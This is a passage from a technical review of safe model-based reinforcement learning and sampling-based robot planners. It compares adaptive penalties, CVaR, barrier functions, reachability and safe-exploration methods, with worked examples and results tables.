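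A penalty can also enforce a chance constraint, which limits the probability of failure. In *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, Patil, Duarte and colleagues (2025) end each run at the first violation. The probability of failure is then the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. Adding a fixed penalty per failure to the expected cost therefore gives the Lagrangian of the chance-constrained problem, up to a constant, so the constraint doesn't have to be replaced with a stricter limit on the expected number of steps in the danger zone. Under an assumption about the dynamics and the cost, they prove that minimizing the penalized cost with the best penalty weight solves the constrained problem.

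*Advancing Frontiers of Path Integral Theory for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) describes an algorithm for finding this penalty. The algorithm starts with a penalty of zero and computes the probability of failure under the best controller for that penalty. If the probability is above the permitted limit, the algorithm picks a positive penalty and adjusts it in proportion to the gap between the computed and permitted probabilities until they match. The search can take place in simulation, so the robot doesn't have to fail for the penalty to rise. But the computed probability is only as accurate as the dynamics model behind it, and a robot early in learning doesn't have an accurate one.

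### A margin for model uncertainty

A wrong model can predict that a crossing will stay within the budget when in reality it won't. The method of Ma and colleagues, called CAP (conservative and adaptive penalty), adds a margin for this. It replaces the predicted safety cost $c$ of each step with

$$c(s,a) + \kappa\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures the model's uncertainty about action $a$ in state $s$, and $\kappa$ sets the size of the margin. The planner must keep the total of this inflated cost within the budget. If $\kappa$ is 1 and $u$ is 0.3, a step on dry but unfamiliar ground counts as 0.3 of a step in the mud, and ten such steps exceed a budget of 2. A longer route over familiar ground may still be acceptable. As the robot collects data, $u$ shrinks and the shorter route opens up.

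After each episode, CAP compares the real safety cost $J_c$ with the limit $C$ and updates

$$\kappa \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \kappa + \alpha\,(J_c - C)\right),$$

with a step size $\alpha$. The formula looks like the update of a Lagrange multiplier, but it changes how much the planner distrusts its model, whereas a multiplier changes how much a violation costs.

The theory behind the margin is simple. If it is at least as large as the effect of the model's errors on the safety cost, any plan within the inflated budget is also within the real one. For problems with a finite set of states $\mathcal{S}$ and actions $\mathcal{A}$, Ma and colleagues prove that this holds with probability $1-\delta$ if

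$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{8\,n(s,a)}\,\ln\frac{4\,|\mathcal{S}|\,|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}}$$

and a constant from the theorem takes the place of $\kappa$. Here $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the robot has tried the action in that state. A slightly larger $u$ extends the guarantee to every round of training.

The formula needs a lot of data to give a useful bound on the distance between the learned and the true distribution of next states. That distance can't exceed 1, so a bound above 1 is uninformative. With 64 states, 4 actions and a $\delta$ of 5%, the bound is above 1 for fewer than 80 tries of the same action in the same state, and it is still 0.89 after 100. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such a margin can leave the planner without any acceptable plan. In practice they use $\kappa/\sqrt{n}$ and tune $\kappa$ from feedback, which the theorem doesn't cover.

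In a small test on 100 random gridworlds of 64 cells, where the agent slipped in a random direction on 20% of its moves, CAP with a tuned $\kappa$ never produced a policy that broke the safety limit in 30 rounds of training. Fixed positive values of $\kappa$ led to between 0.7 and 6 unsafe policies on average, and using no margin led to 10.2. The tuned version also earned more reward than any of the fixed positive values. It probably helped that the algorithm begins with $\kappa = 10$ and halves it until the planner can find a plan, so the first plan is about as cautious as the problem allows.

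Ma and colleagues then combined CAP with CEM and learned neural network models. Their version of CEM picks as elites the highest-reward action sequences that meet the inflated budget. If too few do, it picks the sequences with the lowest safety cost, so the planner always has an action to execute. In HalfCheetah, a running task, the speed limit was half the average speed of an expert trained without constraints. In Car-Racing, where the planner had to learn from images, any skid was a violation. Training lasted 100 episodes in HalfCheetah and about 200 in Car-Racing.

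| $\kappa$ | HalfCheetah: violating episodes | HalfCheetah: return | Car-Racing: violating episodes | Car-Racing: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 1.7 | 1,456 | 93.3 | 21.7 |
| 10 | 0 | −37 | 52.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1,093 | 30.3 | 6.2 |
| 0.1 | 70.0 | 1,774 | 149.0 | 35.4 |
| 0 | 80.0 | 1,588 | 184.0 | 26.9 |

CAP had fewer than 2 violating episodes in 100 while teaching a robot to run in HalfCheetah. A model-free method with a Lagrange multiplier needed ten times as many steps to reach a similar return and had 108 violating episodes on the way. In Car-Racing, however, CAP skidded in nearly half of its training episodes.

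In the table, a fixed $\kappa$ of 1 was also safer than the adaptive version in both tasks, but it earned 25% less reward in HalfCheetah and 71% less in Car-Racing. The argument for adapting is that nobody knows a good value beforehand. A designer who guessed 0.1 for HalfCheetah would have had 70 episodes with violations. The adaptive $\kappa$ started at 1 in HalfCheetah and at 0.1 in Car-Racing, which may explain part of the difference between the tasks.

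### A new weight at every decision

CAP adjusts its margin once per episode, but the right weight can change within seconds, for example when a car leaves a straight and enters a bend. Zang and colleagues therefore choose new weights at every decision. Their planner draws many candidate weights at random between zero and a maximum and runs the MPPI average separately for each. All the candidates share one batch of rollouts, so on a graphics processor this takes little longer than ordinary MPPI. The planner then checks each resulting plan and executes the best-scoring one that stays within the limits or, if none does, the one with the smallest total violation.

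Unlike ordinary MPPI, this planner therefore detects when averaging two detours around the mud produces a plan that goes through it. It can then switch to a weight whose plan goes around the mud, if there is one.

Zang and colleagues also require each plan to end in the region spanned by the states of earlier successful runs. Their method therefore needs at least one safe run to start with, from a human or a slow controller. In simulated racing, the car completed 150 successive runs without leaving the track and kept getting faster until its lap time levelled off. An earlier method, which used CEM and a constant high cost for violations, often crashed about halfway through the series. CEM seems to be a major cause, because Zang and colleagues' own method also failed when they replaced MPPI with CEM. On a real one-fifth-scale car on grass, their method raised the average speed from 2 to 3.5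 m/s without a crash. The planner used a fixed, somewhat inaccurate model of the car throughout and learned only the expected cost of finishing from each state. Zang and colleagues leave unknown dynamics to future work.

*DM-MPPI* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measures risk as the share of rollouts that violate a constraint. It computes this share at each decision and averages it over time, giving the newest value a weight of 0.1. The penalty rises while the average is above a target and falls while it is below. Suppose the target is 5%, the average starts at zero, and 20% of the rollouts suddenly enter the mud. Over three decisions the average goes to 2%, 3.8% and 5.4%, so the penalty starts to rise at the third. At ten decisions per second, that is about 0.3 seconds after the danger appeared.

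This signal doesn't require a real violation, but it has two weaknesses. The share counts predicted violations, so if the model underestimates wheel slip, the share will be low when it should be high. The share also depends on how widely the planner samples. When a robot drives safely along the edge of the mud, many rollouts may enter the mud, and the penalty would rise even though the executed plan stayed out of it.

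The tests by Li and colleagues don't show whether the adaptive penalty works. Their full method averaged 0.8 boundary violations on one simulated track and 1.0 on another, compared with 0.7 and 1.3 for ordinary MPPI, which also used 500 rollouts. With only eight random seeds, these differences could be due to chance. None of the comparisons isolates the penalty's effect. The full method also changed the sampling noise, the temperature and the boundary cost, and it kept only the 100 rollouts with the most predicted influence on the next action.

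### Scoring the worst outcomes

The measurements so far are averages or counts, which can hide a rare but severe outcome. Suppose the planner simulates one action sequence ten times, each time with slightly different wheel slip. The robot misses the mud in eight simulations, spends 4 steps there in one, and spends 36 in another, for an average of 4 steps. A second sequence crosses the edge of the mud for 4 steps in all ten simulations. A penalty on the average is the same for both sequences.

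Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the mean of a chosen share of outcomes, the worst ones. With a share of 20%, it averages the two worst simulations, which gives $(4+36)/2 = 20$ steps for the first sequence and 4 for the second. If the 36 steps in the first sequence were 4, its CVaR would drop from 20 to 4, but the probability of entering the mud would still be 20%, so a chance constraint can't distinguish the two cases. In *Risk-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral Control Using Conditional Value-at-Risk*, Yin, Zhang and Tsiotras (2022) criticize chance constraints for limiting how often violations happen but ignoring how serious they are.

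Their planner first simulates each action sequence without disturbances, as MPPI normally does, and then repeats the simulation several times with random disturbances. If the CVaR of the repeated simulations exceeds a threshold, the planner multiplies the CVaR by a constant and adds the result to the rollout's cost. With a threshold of 10 and a constant of 1, the first sequence above would incur a penalty of 20 and the second none. The extra simulations multiply the computing work, but on a graphics processor the planner still made up to 80 decisions per second. Yin and colleagues report far fewer collisions than with ordinary MPPI at about the same lap time. But their disturbances represent noise in the system, which more data wouldn't remove.

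With a learned model, the repeated simulations can also represent uncertainty about the dynamics. If one of five networks predicts mud, CVaR, taken as the mean of the worst 20%, applies the full penalty $P$ rather than a fifth of it, even if $P$ is small, because that network makes up the entire worst 20%.

Wang, Zhu and Johnson (2023), in *Pay Attention to How You Drive*, applied this idea to off-road driving. They trained a model on many simulated robots with randomly varied size, weight, motors, suspension and grip. On a new robot, the model takes in every state and action recorded so far and predicts a range of possible next states. At first the range is wide because the robot could be like any of those seen in training, and the worst predicted outcomes of a fast turn are bad. As the robot drives, the range narrows, the worst predicted outcomes improve, and the planner drives faster without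 anyone changing the penalty weight.

Wang and colleagues compared MPPI with and without CVaR on 1,000 new simulated robots, using the same learned model for both. Each robot drove a track five times, starting with no data of its own. Leaving the track or exceeding a limit on sideways acceleration counted as a violation. The planner with CVaR averaged 0.015 violations per run, compared with 0.49 for the planner that used only the average prediction. The CVaR planner was also significantly slower. Part of the speed gap is misleading, because the simulator returned the robot to the middle of the track after each violation without adding any time, so the planner without CVaR gained from driving off the track.

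They also ran ten trials with a real robot on concrete, dirt and gravel, sometimes with slippery plastic tyres. The adaptive planner completed every run without a violation, whereas a planner trained on a single simulated robot did so in 40% of runs. The two planners used different models, so the trials are better evidence for the whole system than for CVaR. The simulated comparison isolates CVaR and is the strongest evidence here that measuring risk reduces violations while a robot is still learning about itself.

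### Learning the price without the violations

The obvious objection to adjusting a penalty from experience is that the penalty rises only after violations. In the worked example, the penalty weight was zero until the robot had driven through the mud, and a robot that sank there would never use the higher weight. Stooke and colleagues note that convergence proofs for the standard method assume the weight changes more slowly than the policy, which implies many violations before the penalty takes full effect.

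The objection is weaker when the safety cost shows how close the robot is to the limit before it crosses it. In HalfCheetah the safety cost was speed, so an episode just under the limit already showed that the robot was close, and $\kappa$ could settle without many violations. In Car-Racing the limit was zero, so $\kappa$ could rise only after a skid. A danger-zone indicator resembles the second case, because it stays at zero until the robot enters the zone. A designer can reduce this problem by widening the zone, for example with a 20 cm ring around the mud, and setting $\kappa$ from harmless entries into the ring. This works only if the ring is wider than the model's errors.

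Advocates of CAP and CVaR propose a more general answer: raise the penalty with uncertainty, before anything goes wrong. On ground the robot has never crossed, $u$ is large and the simulated outcomes vary widely, so the planner chooses cautious actions from the first run. The off-road results support this, since the average of 0.015 violations includes the runs in which the robot started with no data of its own.

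Wang and colleagues obtained this caution from simulated robots, whose crashes during training did no damage, but they assume that the real robot lies within the range they simulated. CAP had no such preparation, and its initial data came from random actions that its margin couldn't make safe. Both methods also depend on the uncertainty being large where the model is wrong, but learned models can be wrong while their estimated uncertainty is low. In HalfCheetah, CAP measured uncertainty as the largest spread that any one network predicted for the next state. Chua and colleagues treat that spread as noise in the system, not as a sign of too little data. If a robot's networks all predicted firm ground with little spread, the planner would add almost no penalty for driving into the mud.

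## The case for enforcing constraints in the planner

A penalty lets the planner trade safety for task performance, whether the designer fixes the penalty's weight or the planner adjusts it. Raising the rally car's desired speed was enough to make plans with sliding score better despite the penalty. Advocates of constraints argue that safety shouldn't depend on this trade-off. They want the constraint to determine which plans are allowed, and the task cost only to rank those plans.

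Yin, Dawson and colleagues (2023) argue in *Shield Model Predictive Path Integral* that ordinary MPPI can lead to reward hacking, because the designer has to balance penalties against rewards by hand and the planner may exploit a loophole in that balance. A penalty also can't help if none of the sampled rollouts is safe, because the "optimal" solution then violates the constraint too, as Honda puts it.

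Limiting the planner to safe plans requires defining a safe plan, and "no step in the danger zone" is too weak a definition.

### Outside the danger zone but unable to stop

Suppose a vehicle is driving at 10 m/s towards a ditch and can brake at 5 m/s² at most. It needs $10^2/(2\times 5) = 10$ m to stop. It travels half a metre in each 0.05-second time step, so a planner that checks only the next state detects no violation until the vehicle is half a metre from the edge. By then the vehicle is 9.5 m past the last point where it could have braked in time.

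Longer rollouts help, but stopping from 20 m/s takes 4 seconds, which is beyond Nav2's 2.8-second horizon.

The planner therefore needs a control-invariant set, which is a set of states from each of which some available action keeps the system in the set. If $d$ is the distance to the ditch, $v$ the speed and $a$ the strongest braking, the vehicle's set is

$$d \ge \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If the vehicle brakes fully from any state in this set, it still has room to finish stopping, so the next state is also in the set. At 10 m/s, a vehicle 12 m from the ditch is in the set and one 8 m away is not, although neither has reached the ditch.

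*Reachability-Guided Sequential Quadratic Programming-Guarded Model Predictive Path Integral* (Didier, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains that classical predictive control requires every plan to end in such a set. At the next decision, the planner can reuse the rest of the old plan and add one action that keeps the vehicle in the set, so it always has an acceptable plan, a property called recursive feasibility. The racing planner of Zang and colleagues applied the same idea by requiring each plan to end among the states of earlier successful runs. But this reasoning relies on the vehicle ending up where the model predicted. If it doesn't, the rest of the old plan starts from the wrong state and may no longer be safe.

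### Computing the states from which failure is unavoidable

For a vehicle that only brakes, a formula gives the control-invariant set. For one that can also steer among obstacles, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes it numerically. Let $c(x)$ be the signed distance to the edge of the danger zone, negative outside the zone and positive inside. The method computes

$$V(x) = \min_{\text{actions}}\ \max_{k}\ c(x_k),$$

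which is the worst moment of the best possible attempt to stay safe. If $V(x)$ is positive, every sequence of actions enters the danger zone at some point, so failure is unavoidable. The states with $V(x) \le 0$ form the largest control-invariant set outside the zone. For the braking vehicle, $V = v^2/(2a) - d$. At 10 m/s this is −2 m when the ditch is 12 m away, since the vehicle can stop with 2 m to spare, and +2 m when the ditch is 8 m away. The value function also provides a safe controller, which picks the action that leads to the lowest $V$.

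This knowledge can replace a long horizon. In simulated races with a simple car model and 50 random arrangements of obstacles, ReSQ-MPPI, the planner of Didier and colleagues, had no collisions with a horizon of 1 second or 0.2 seconds, although its laps took nearly twice as long with the shorter horizon. At 0.1 seconds, it collided in 38% of the runs.

However, the method takes a lot of computation because its table needs a value for every state and so grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, four variables need 100 million entries and eight need $10^{16}$. Didier and colleagues needed about 20 minutes per map on a fast graphics processor for the simple model, which tracks position, heading and speed. They judged the computation impractical for an eight-variable model with tyre slip, so for that model they used the simple model's values as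 a guide. The values also depend on the dynamics, so they go out of date whenever a robot that is still learning refits its model.

### Limiting the speed of approach

A barrier function $h$ turns safety into a condition on a single step. It is positive in the safe set, zero on the boundary and negative outside. Parwana, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *BR-MPPI*, give the usual discrete condition, which can be written as

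$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x_t), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

Suppose $h$ is the clearance to the mud and $\alpha$ is 0.05. The robot may lose at most 10 cm of clearance in the next step if it has 2 m, 5 cm if it has 1 m, and none at the edge. After $k$ steps it still has at least $0.95^k$ of its original clearance, so it never crosses the edge. The small robot covers 2.5 cm per step at its top speed of 0.5 m/s, so the condition starts to slow it 0.5 m from the mud. One second later, it is still at least 18 cm away.

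The condition also applies to a robot that is already in the mud. If $h$ is −10 cm, the next value must be at least −9.5 cm, so the robot has to start backing out. Yin and colleagues prove that a system outside the safe set converges to it if every later action meets the condition.

The weakness is that such an action may not exist, depending on the choice of $h$. Suppose the designer of the fast vehicle uses the distance to the ditch as $h$. At 10 m/s and 10 m from the edge, the condition allows the distance to shrink by 0.5 m in one step, which is exactly how far the vehicle travels. In the next step it allows only 0.475 m. The vehicle's average speed would have to fall from 10 to 9.5 m/s between the two steps, which requires braking of at least 10 m/s², twice what the vehicle can do.

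A better barrier is the distance that would remain after stopping, $h = d - v^2/(2a)$, which equals $-V$ from the reachability calculation. Full braking keeps $h$ constant, so at least one action always meets the condition. At 10 m/s and 12 m from the ditch, $h$ is 2 m, and limiting its decrease to 0.1 m requires braking at about 4 m/s².

Parwana and colleagues note that engineers often use a candidate barrier without showing that every state in the safe set has an action that satisfies the barrier condition. Didier and colleagues criticise several MPPI planners, including Shield-MPPI, for relying on simple distances that don't certify control invariance.

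### Four places to enforce a constraint

A sampling-based planner can reject unsafe rollouts, reshape the distribution it samples from, correct each sampled action, or filter the action it executes.

The simplest way to enforce a constraint in the planner is to reject every sampled rollout that violates it. SC-MPPI, which Gandhi, Almubarak and Theodorou (2023) present in *Safe Importance Sampling in Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, assigns an infinite cost to any rollout that leaves the safe set, so the rollout gets zero weight however high its task reward. But the average of the accepted rollouts can still be unsafe, and the planner has nothing to average if it rejects them all.

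SC-MPPI therefore also reshapes the sampling. It adds a barrier state $\beta$ to the model, a number that goes to infinity as the robot approaches the edge of the safe set. In each rollout, the planner adds feedback proportional to $\beta$ to the sampled action, which pushes the rollout away from the edge more strongly the closer it gets. The feedback gains come from a separate optimisation, mainly for safety, so the designer can tune the task cost without rebalancing it against safety. The optimisation takes less than 10 ms.

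Parwana and colleagues describe a more formal alternative, which chooses the mean and covariance of the sampled actions to satisfy barrier conditions. It has to solve a semidefinite program, a computationally demanding type of convex optimisation, at every step of every rollout, so the planner has time for fewer rollouts. Reshaping the sampling distribution makes good samples more common, but Yin and colleagues caution that restricting it can also limit exploration and produce worse plans.

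*Exact-Safe MPPI* (Coker and Cui, 2026) instead corrects each sampled action. Before each simulated step, a small optimisation finds the action closest to the sampled one that meets the barrier condition, and the rollout continues with it. The executed action is corrected in the same way. DualGuard-MPPI is similar but uses reachability. It replaces a sampled action with the safe controller's action if the next state would leave the control-invariant set.

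Correcting the samples makes the planner sensitive to errors that overstate the danger. With several obstacles, the relevant barrier is the smallest one. An earlier method, GS-MPPI, replaces this minimum with a smooth approximation that is always lower. When two barriers are equal, the approximation is too low by $\ln 2/\rho$, where $\rho$ sets its sharpness. In one of Coker and Cui's tests, the true barrier at the centre of a gap between two round obstacles was 0.606. With $\rho = 1$ the approximation was −0.087, so the filter treated the open gap as closed. More rollouts couldn't help, because the filter kept all of them out of the gap.

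In 1,050 simulated runs where the theory predicted a closed gap, the smooth version never got through. A very sharp approximation instead led to violations through numerical errors, with 34 at $\rho = 200$ and 53 at $\rho = 1{,}000$ on a map with nine constraints. Exact-Safe MPPI uses the exact minimum and enforces every barrier whose value is close to it. It had no violations on that map, whereas a version that enforced only the smallest barrier did.

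A safety filter on the executed action requires the fewest changes. MPPI plans as usual and proposes an action $u_{\text{MPPI}}$, and the filter solves

$$\min_{u}\ \|u-u_{\text{MPPI}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad h(f(x,u)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x),$$

where $f$ is the model. If the proposal already meets the condition, the filter leaves it alone.

Shield-MPPI combines this idea with a penalty on each rollout, proportional to how far the rollout violates the barrier condition. The penalty applies while the robot is still outside the danger zone but approaching too fast, so a shorter planning horizon is enough. A repair stage then adjusts the first few actions of the averaged plan in the direction that most reduces the remaining violation. Yin and colleagues report that on an autonomous racing platform the method reduced the chance of a crash to almost zero and raised speed by 10–15%, with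 less than 0.5% of MPPI's usual number of rollouts.

ReSQ-MPPI applies the constraints to the whole plan when MPPI averages the sampled plans. Didier and colleagues show that this average is the plan with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to all the samples. They add the dynamics and the safety constraints to this minimisation. If the average is safe, the result is the same as MPPI's. If two detours average to a path through the mud, the solution is the closest plan that stays out of it.

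### Distorted weights and short-sighted filters

Honda objects that correcting samples distorts their density. MPPI's weights are derived for actions drawn from a Gaussian around the current plan. Suppose 300 of the robot's 1,000 rollouts head for the mud at different angles, and the filter bends them all to run along the mud's edge. The planner then has many similar rollouts there, which the weights don't account for, and the average shifts towards them. Exact-Safe MPPI averages the original noise, weighted by the costs of the corrected rollouts, so the resulting plan may need correcting again before execution.

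This bias mainly affects how well the robot does its task, because the final filter still checks the executed action. Honda describes a more principled approach that builds the constraints into the inference, but it requires repeated updates and more computing time.

Filtering only the executed action leaves the rollouts and their weights unchanged, but the robot's motion can then differ from the plan. Parwana and colleagues call controllers that enforce a barrier condition one instant at a time myopic. Suppose MPPI's plan drives the robot straight at the mud. The closest action that meets the condition is often the same motion at a lower speed, so the filter slows the robot almost to a halt at the edge instead of sending it around. MPPI's rollouts don't include the filter, so its next plan may head straight for the mud again.

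Coker and Cui warn that this mismatch can cause repeated interventions and chattering, where the action switches rapidly back and forth. Simulating the filter inside the rollouts reduces the problem, because the planner then scores a rollout that gets stuck at the edge worse than one that takes a detour.

In *Safety in Augmented Importance Sampling*, Gandhi, Almubarak and colleagues (2022) compared three safe controllers on a point robot that had to follow a path leading through an obstacle. To imitate the random exploration of a sampling-based planner, they added noise with a standard deviation of 10 m/s to actions limited to ±15 m/s. With a barrier-function filter, about 27% of the noisy runs failed to stay safe and reach the target in time. With barrier-state feedback, none of 500 runs had a violation. With a constrained trajectory optimiser, about 60% of runs were unsafe. The optimiser's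 path met the constraint but ran right along the edge of the obstacle, so small deviations caused a violation.

This last result weakens the case for hard constraints when the model is inaccurate. The lowest-cost plan that satisfies a constraint often touches the boundary. A planner with a graded penalty or an uncertainty margin stays further away, but a constrained planner does so only if the designer adds a margin to the constraint. Gandhi and colleagues also note that a planner that checks a barrier only at discrete steps can miss a violation between them. At 10 m/s, for example, a vehicle could pass through a 20 cm post between two steps half a metre apart. They suggest adding a crash cost to reject such rollouts.

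### When no action is allowed

A strict constraint can leave the planner with no permitted action, as happened after one step to the fast vehicle with the distance barrier. The usual remedy is to add a slack variable, which relaxes the constraint but reintroduces a penalty whose weight the designer has to tune.

Coker and Cui limit the damage by multiplying the slack by the barrier value. In the discrete form used above, their condition becomes roughly

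$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\alpha-\mu)\,h(x_t),$$

where $\mu$ is the slack and the optimisation adds a cost proportional to $\mu^2$. With 2 m of clearance and $\alpha = 0.05$, a slack of 0.1 raises the permitted loss from 10 to 30 cm. With 1 cm of clearance, it raises it by just 1 mm, and at the boundary it has no effect. The robot can therefore pay to approach faster, but not to cross. The price of this arrangement is that slack can't help at the boundary, where the filter has a solution only if some action satisfies every active barrier at once.

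The repair stage of Shield-MPPI always returns an action because it reduces the violation as far as it can in a fixed number of steps and then stops. Yin and colleagues describe it as an effective heuristic. Part of the original argument still holds, because the objective of this stage includes only the violation. The planner may have to accept a violation, but this stage doesn't weigh it against reaching the goal sooner. Exact-Safe MPPI trades slack against the size of the correction. The task still has an indirect influence there, because the action being corrected was chosen for the task.

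ReSQ-MPPI shows how much can depend on the solver. Didier and colleagues write the constraints as hard ones, but their implementation treats them as soft and reuses the previous plan if it finds no feasible one. The full method uses a constrained average, starts the solver from MPPI's plan, and centres the next batch of samples on the solver's result. In a cluttered simulation with 100 pairs of start and goal points, it had no collisions. A version with the same formal constraint that kept only the constrained average collided in 55% of the runs, and the collisions disappeared only when the planner combined all three.

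With the detailed tyre model, the full method finished 98% of its simulated races without a collision. Plain MPPI with a penalty based on the reachability values collided in 38% of its races and finished none, partly because it had few rollouts.

### What must be known about the dynamics

The guarantees behind these planners are conditional, and the conditions mostly concern the model.

| Planner | Source | Guarantee | What must be known or assumed |
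|---|---|---|---|
| SC-MPPI | Gandhi and colleagues | The robot stays in the safe set while the barrier state remains finite | The undisturbed dynamics, accurately enough to compute feedback gains, which are valid near the planned path |
| Shield-MPPI | Yin and colleagues | The robot stays in the safe set, or converges to it from outside, if every executed action meets the barrier condition | The next state for each action; the repair stage must actually achieve the condition |
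| Exact-Safe MPPI | Coker and Cui | The robot never leaves the certified set in continuous time | Exact dynamics in which the action enters linearly; a bounded correction that satisfies all nearby barriers |
| ReSQ-MPPI | Didier and colleagues | Each plan meets the constraints and leaves a feasible plan for the next decision | The full dynamics, a control-invariant set for the end of the plan, and a solver that finds a feasible plan |

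Even with known dynamics, a computer controls the robot in discrete steps. Coker and Cui acknowledge that their theorem doesn't directly cover this case, because a large enough step can take the robot out of the certified set. In their tests, the executed path stayed inside the set with 2 ms steps.

Parwana and colleagues ran SC-MPPI, Shield-MPPI, GS-MPPI and MPPI with a simple filter on five simulated robots, 100 times each, and every method had unsafe runs on at least one robot. The violations don't contradict the theorems, which hold only under conditions that these tests didn't always meet. A distance barrier may require more than the actuators can deliver, and SC-MPPI's feedback is reliable only near the path for which it was computed. GS-MPPI loses its guarantee when the actuators can't carry out the corrected action in full.

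Parwana and colleagues' own planner, BR-MPPI, had no unsafe runs and reached the goal in 87–100% of runs, depending on the robot. It projects each sampled action onto a barrier condition whose rate $\alpha$ is also sampled, and a cost near the boundary favours rates that take the robot away from it. This only encourages safety, and they leave a formal guarantee to future work. BR-MPPI had the best record of the planners compared even though its guarantee was the weakest. They tuned each method separately, but mainly for task success, which may have favoured riskier settings.

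None of these planners learns its dynamics while it runs. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation*, adapt the filter to a robot that does. Their method, SafeCARL, starts from a nominal model based on physics and learns the difference between this model and the robot's real motion. The learned part is linear in the action, as the nominal model is, which keeps the filter's optimisation simple enough to solve in under half a millisecond. MPPI plans with a version of the model drawn at random from those that fit the data, so that the robot explores. The filter then requires

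$$h(\hat f(x,u)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(x) + s,$$

where $\hat f$ is the learned model and $s$ is a safety margin.

The margin $s$ comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets error bounds from the sizes of past errors. SafeCARL compares the predicted and actual values of the barrier condition after each step and sets $s$ to exceed the error in all but a chosen share of cases, 2% in the experiments. An adaptive rule changes the margin when errors exceed it too often or too rarely. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and a margin of 3 cm, the robot in the field could approach the mud only while $0.05h$ was above 3 cm, so it would stop 60 cm away. It could go closer as the model improved and the margin shrank. Zhou and colleagues use a looser $\alpha$ of 0.7, and the same margin would then keep the robot only about 4 cm away.

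They repeated the learning process 100 times each on a simulated cart balancing a pole and a simulated quadrotor. In the cart's nominal model, the cart was 50% too heavy and the pole was half its true weight. The quadrotor's nominal model underestimated its mass by 20% and left out the wind. A learning process counted as safe only if $h$ stayed positive in every training episode.

| Method | Cart: safe | Cart: average lowest $h$ | Quadrotor: safe | Quadrotor: average lowest $h$ |
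|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning planner without a filter | 0% | −1.69 | 0% | −0.26 |
| Filter without a margin | 19% | −0.013 | 0% | −0.029 |
| Filter with a margin | 100% | 0.042 | 98% | 0.010 |

The filter without a margin failed by very little, given that $h$ is 1 at the centre of the safe set. Even with a wrong model, it removed nearly all of the violation by size, but the cart still crossed the boundary in most of its learning processes and the quadrotor in all of its. The margin accounts for the remaining difference. If a slight overshoot into the danger zone is harmless, the filter without a margin might be good enough.

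SafeCARL needs the engineer to supply the nominal model, the barrier function and the knowledge that the action enters the dynamics linearly. The 2% failure rate applies to the condition at a single step, not to a whole run. The margin is based on past errors, mostly from places the robot has already been. If the wheels have gripped well so far, the errors and the margin are small, so the filter will let the robot drive close to the mud just as it reaches ground where the wheels slip.

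## The case for exploring only where safety is established

A margin like SafeCARL's can be too small in unfamiliar situations, so advocates of a stricter approach limit where the robot may go. They want every learning episode to be safe, including the first. The robot starts with behaviour already shown to be safe and tries something new only when the evidence rules out a violation.

*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* (As, Krause and Sukhija, 2024) divides the problem into three tasks: estimating which policies are safe even if the model is wrong, improving the policy within that set, and enlarging the set. The uncertainty margin of Ma and colleagues does not enlarge the set, because nothing in the objective sends the robot to the edge of unfamiliar ground to learn about it.

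### How the safe set grows

Suppose the robot drives straight at the mud, whose near edge is 1.5 m from the start, and brakes from top speed. It has to learn its overrun, which is how far it slides after braking at a given place. The designer has tested stops on the first 0.5 m of ground and measured an overrun of 5 cm, accurate to 1 cm. The designer also assumes that the overrun changes by at most 50 cm per metre of ground. If $x_0$ is the farthest place tested so far, the robot may brake at $x$ only if

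$$x + 0.06 + 0.5\,(x-x_0) \le 1.5,$$

where the terms after $x$ add up to the longest overrun consistent with the data. On each trip the robot brakes at the farthest place allowed, because it is least certain of the overrun there and so learns most. The table assumes that the real overrun is 5 cm everywhere.

| Trip | Farthest braking point allowed | Longest plausible overrun there | Measured overrun |
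|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 m | 37 cm | 5 cm |
| 2 | 1.34 m | 16 cm | 5 cm |
| 3 | 1.41 m | 9 cm | 5 cm |
| 4 | 1.43 m | 7 cm | 5 cm |

The braking point approaches 1.44 m, where a 6 cm overrun would take the robot exactly to the edge. The set grows more slowly on worse ground. If the robot had overrun by 20 cm on the first trip, it would have stopped at 1.33 m, still clear of the mud, and the next braking point would have been 1.24 m.

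The full procedure works the same way, but with the whole dynamics instead of the overrun and a policy or plan instead of the braking point.

1. Fit a model and bound its error. A common choice is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives each prediction $\mu$ an uncertainty $\sigma$, which is larger far from the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true dynamics $f^*$ satisfy

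$$|f^*_j(x,u) - \mu_j(x,u)| \le \beta\,\sigma_j(x,u)$$

for every state $x$, action $u$ and state variable $j$, after every update. The factor $\beta$ depends on $\delta$ and on how irregular the dynamics may be.

2. Treat every model within this bound as plausible, and keep a plan only if it is safe under all of them.
3. From the plans that remain, execute one that leads through states where the model is uncertain.
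4. Refit the model to the new data. Fewer models are now plausible, so more plans pass the test.

The planner is pessimistic about safety and judges each trip using the worst plausible model. It can be optimistic about learning and use whichever plausible model predicts the most information, because an error in that prediction only wastes a trip.

### A guarantee for every episode

As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024), in *ACTSAFE*, give a version of this procedure with a proof. ActSafe limits the expected safety cost of each episode to a budget $d$, like the budget on steps in the mud. It starts from a set of policies known to meet the budget. It then admits a new policy $\pi$ if some policy $\pi'$ already in the set satisfies

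$$P_n(\pi') + D(\pi,\pi') \le d,$$

where $P_n(\pi')$ is the expected cost of $\pi'$ under the worst plausible model and $D$ bounds how much the switch to $\pi$ could add. If the worst case for a familiar route is 0.5 steps in the mud and the budget is 2, a new route may add up to 1.5.

The bound $D$ is very cautious. For a cost of at most 1 per step that depends only on the state, it becomes

$$D(\pi,\pi') = T\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\min\left(\frac{L_f\,\|\pi'(s_t)-\pi(s_t)\|}{\sigma_w},\,1\right)\right],$$

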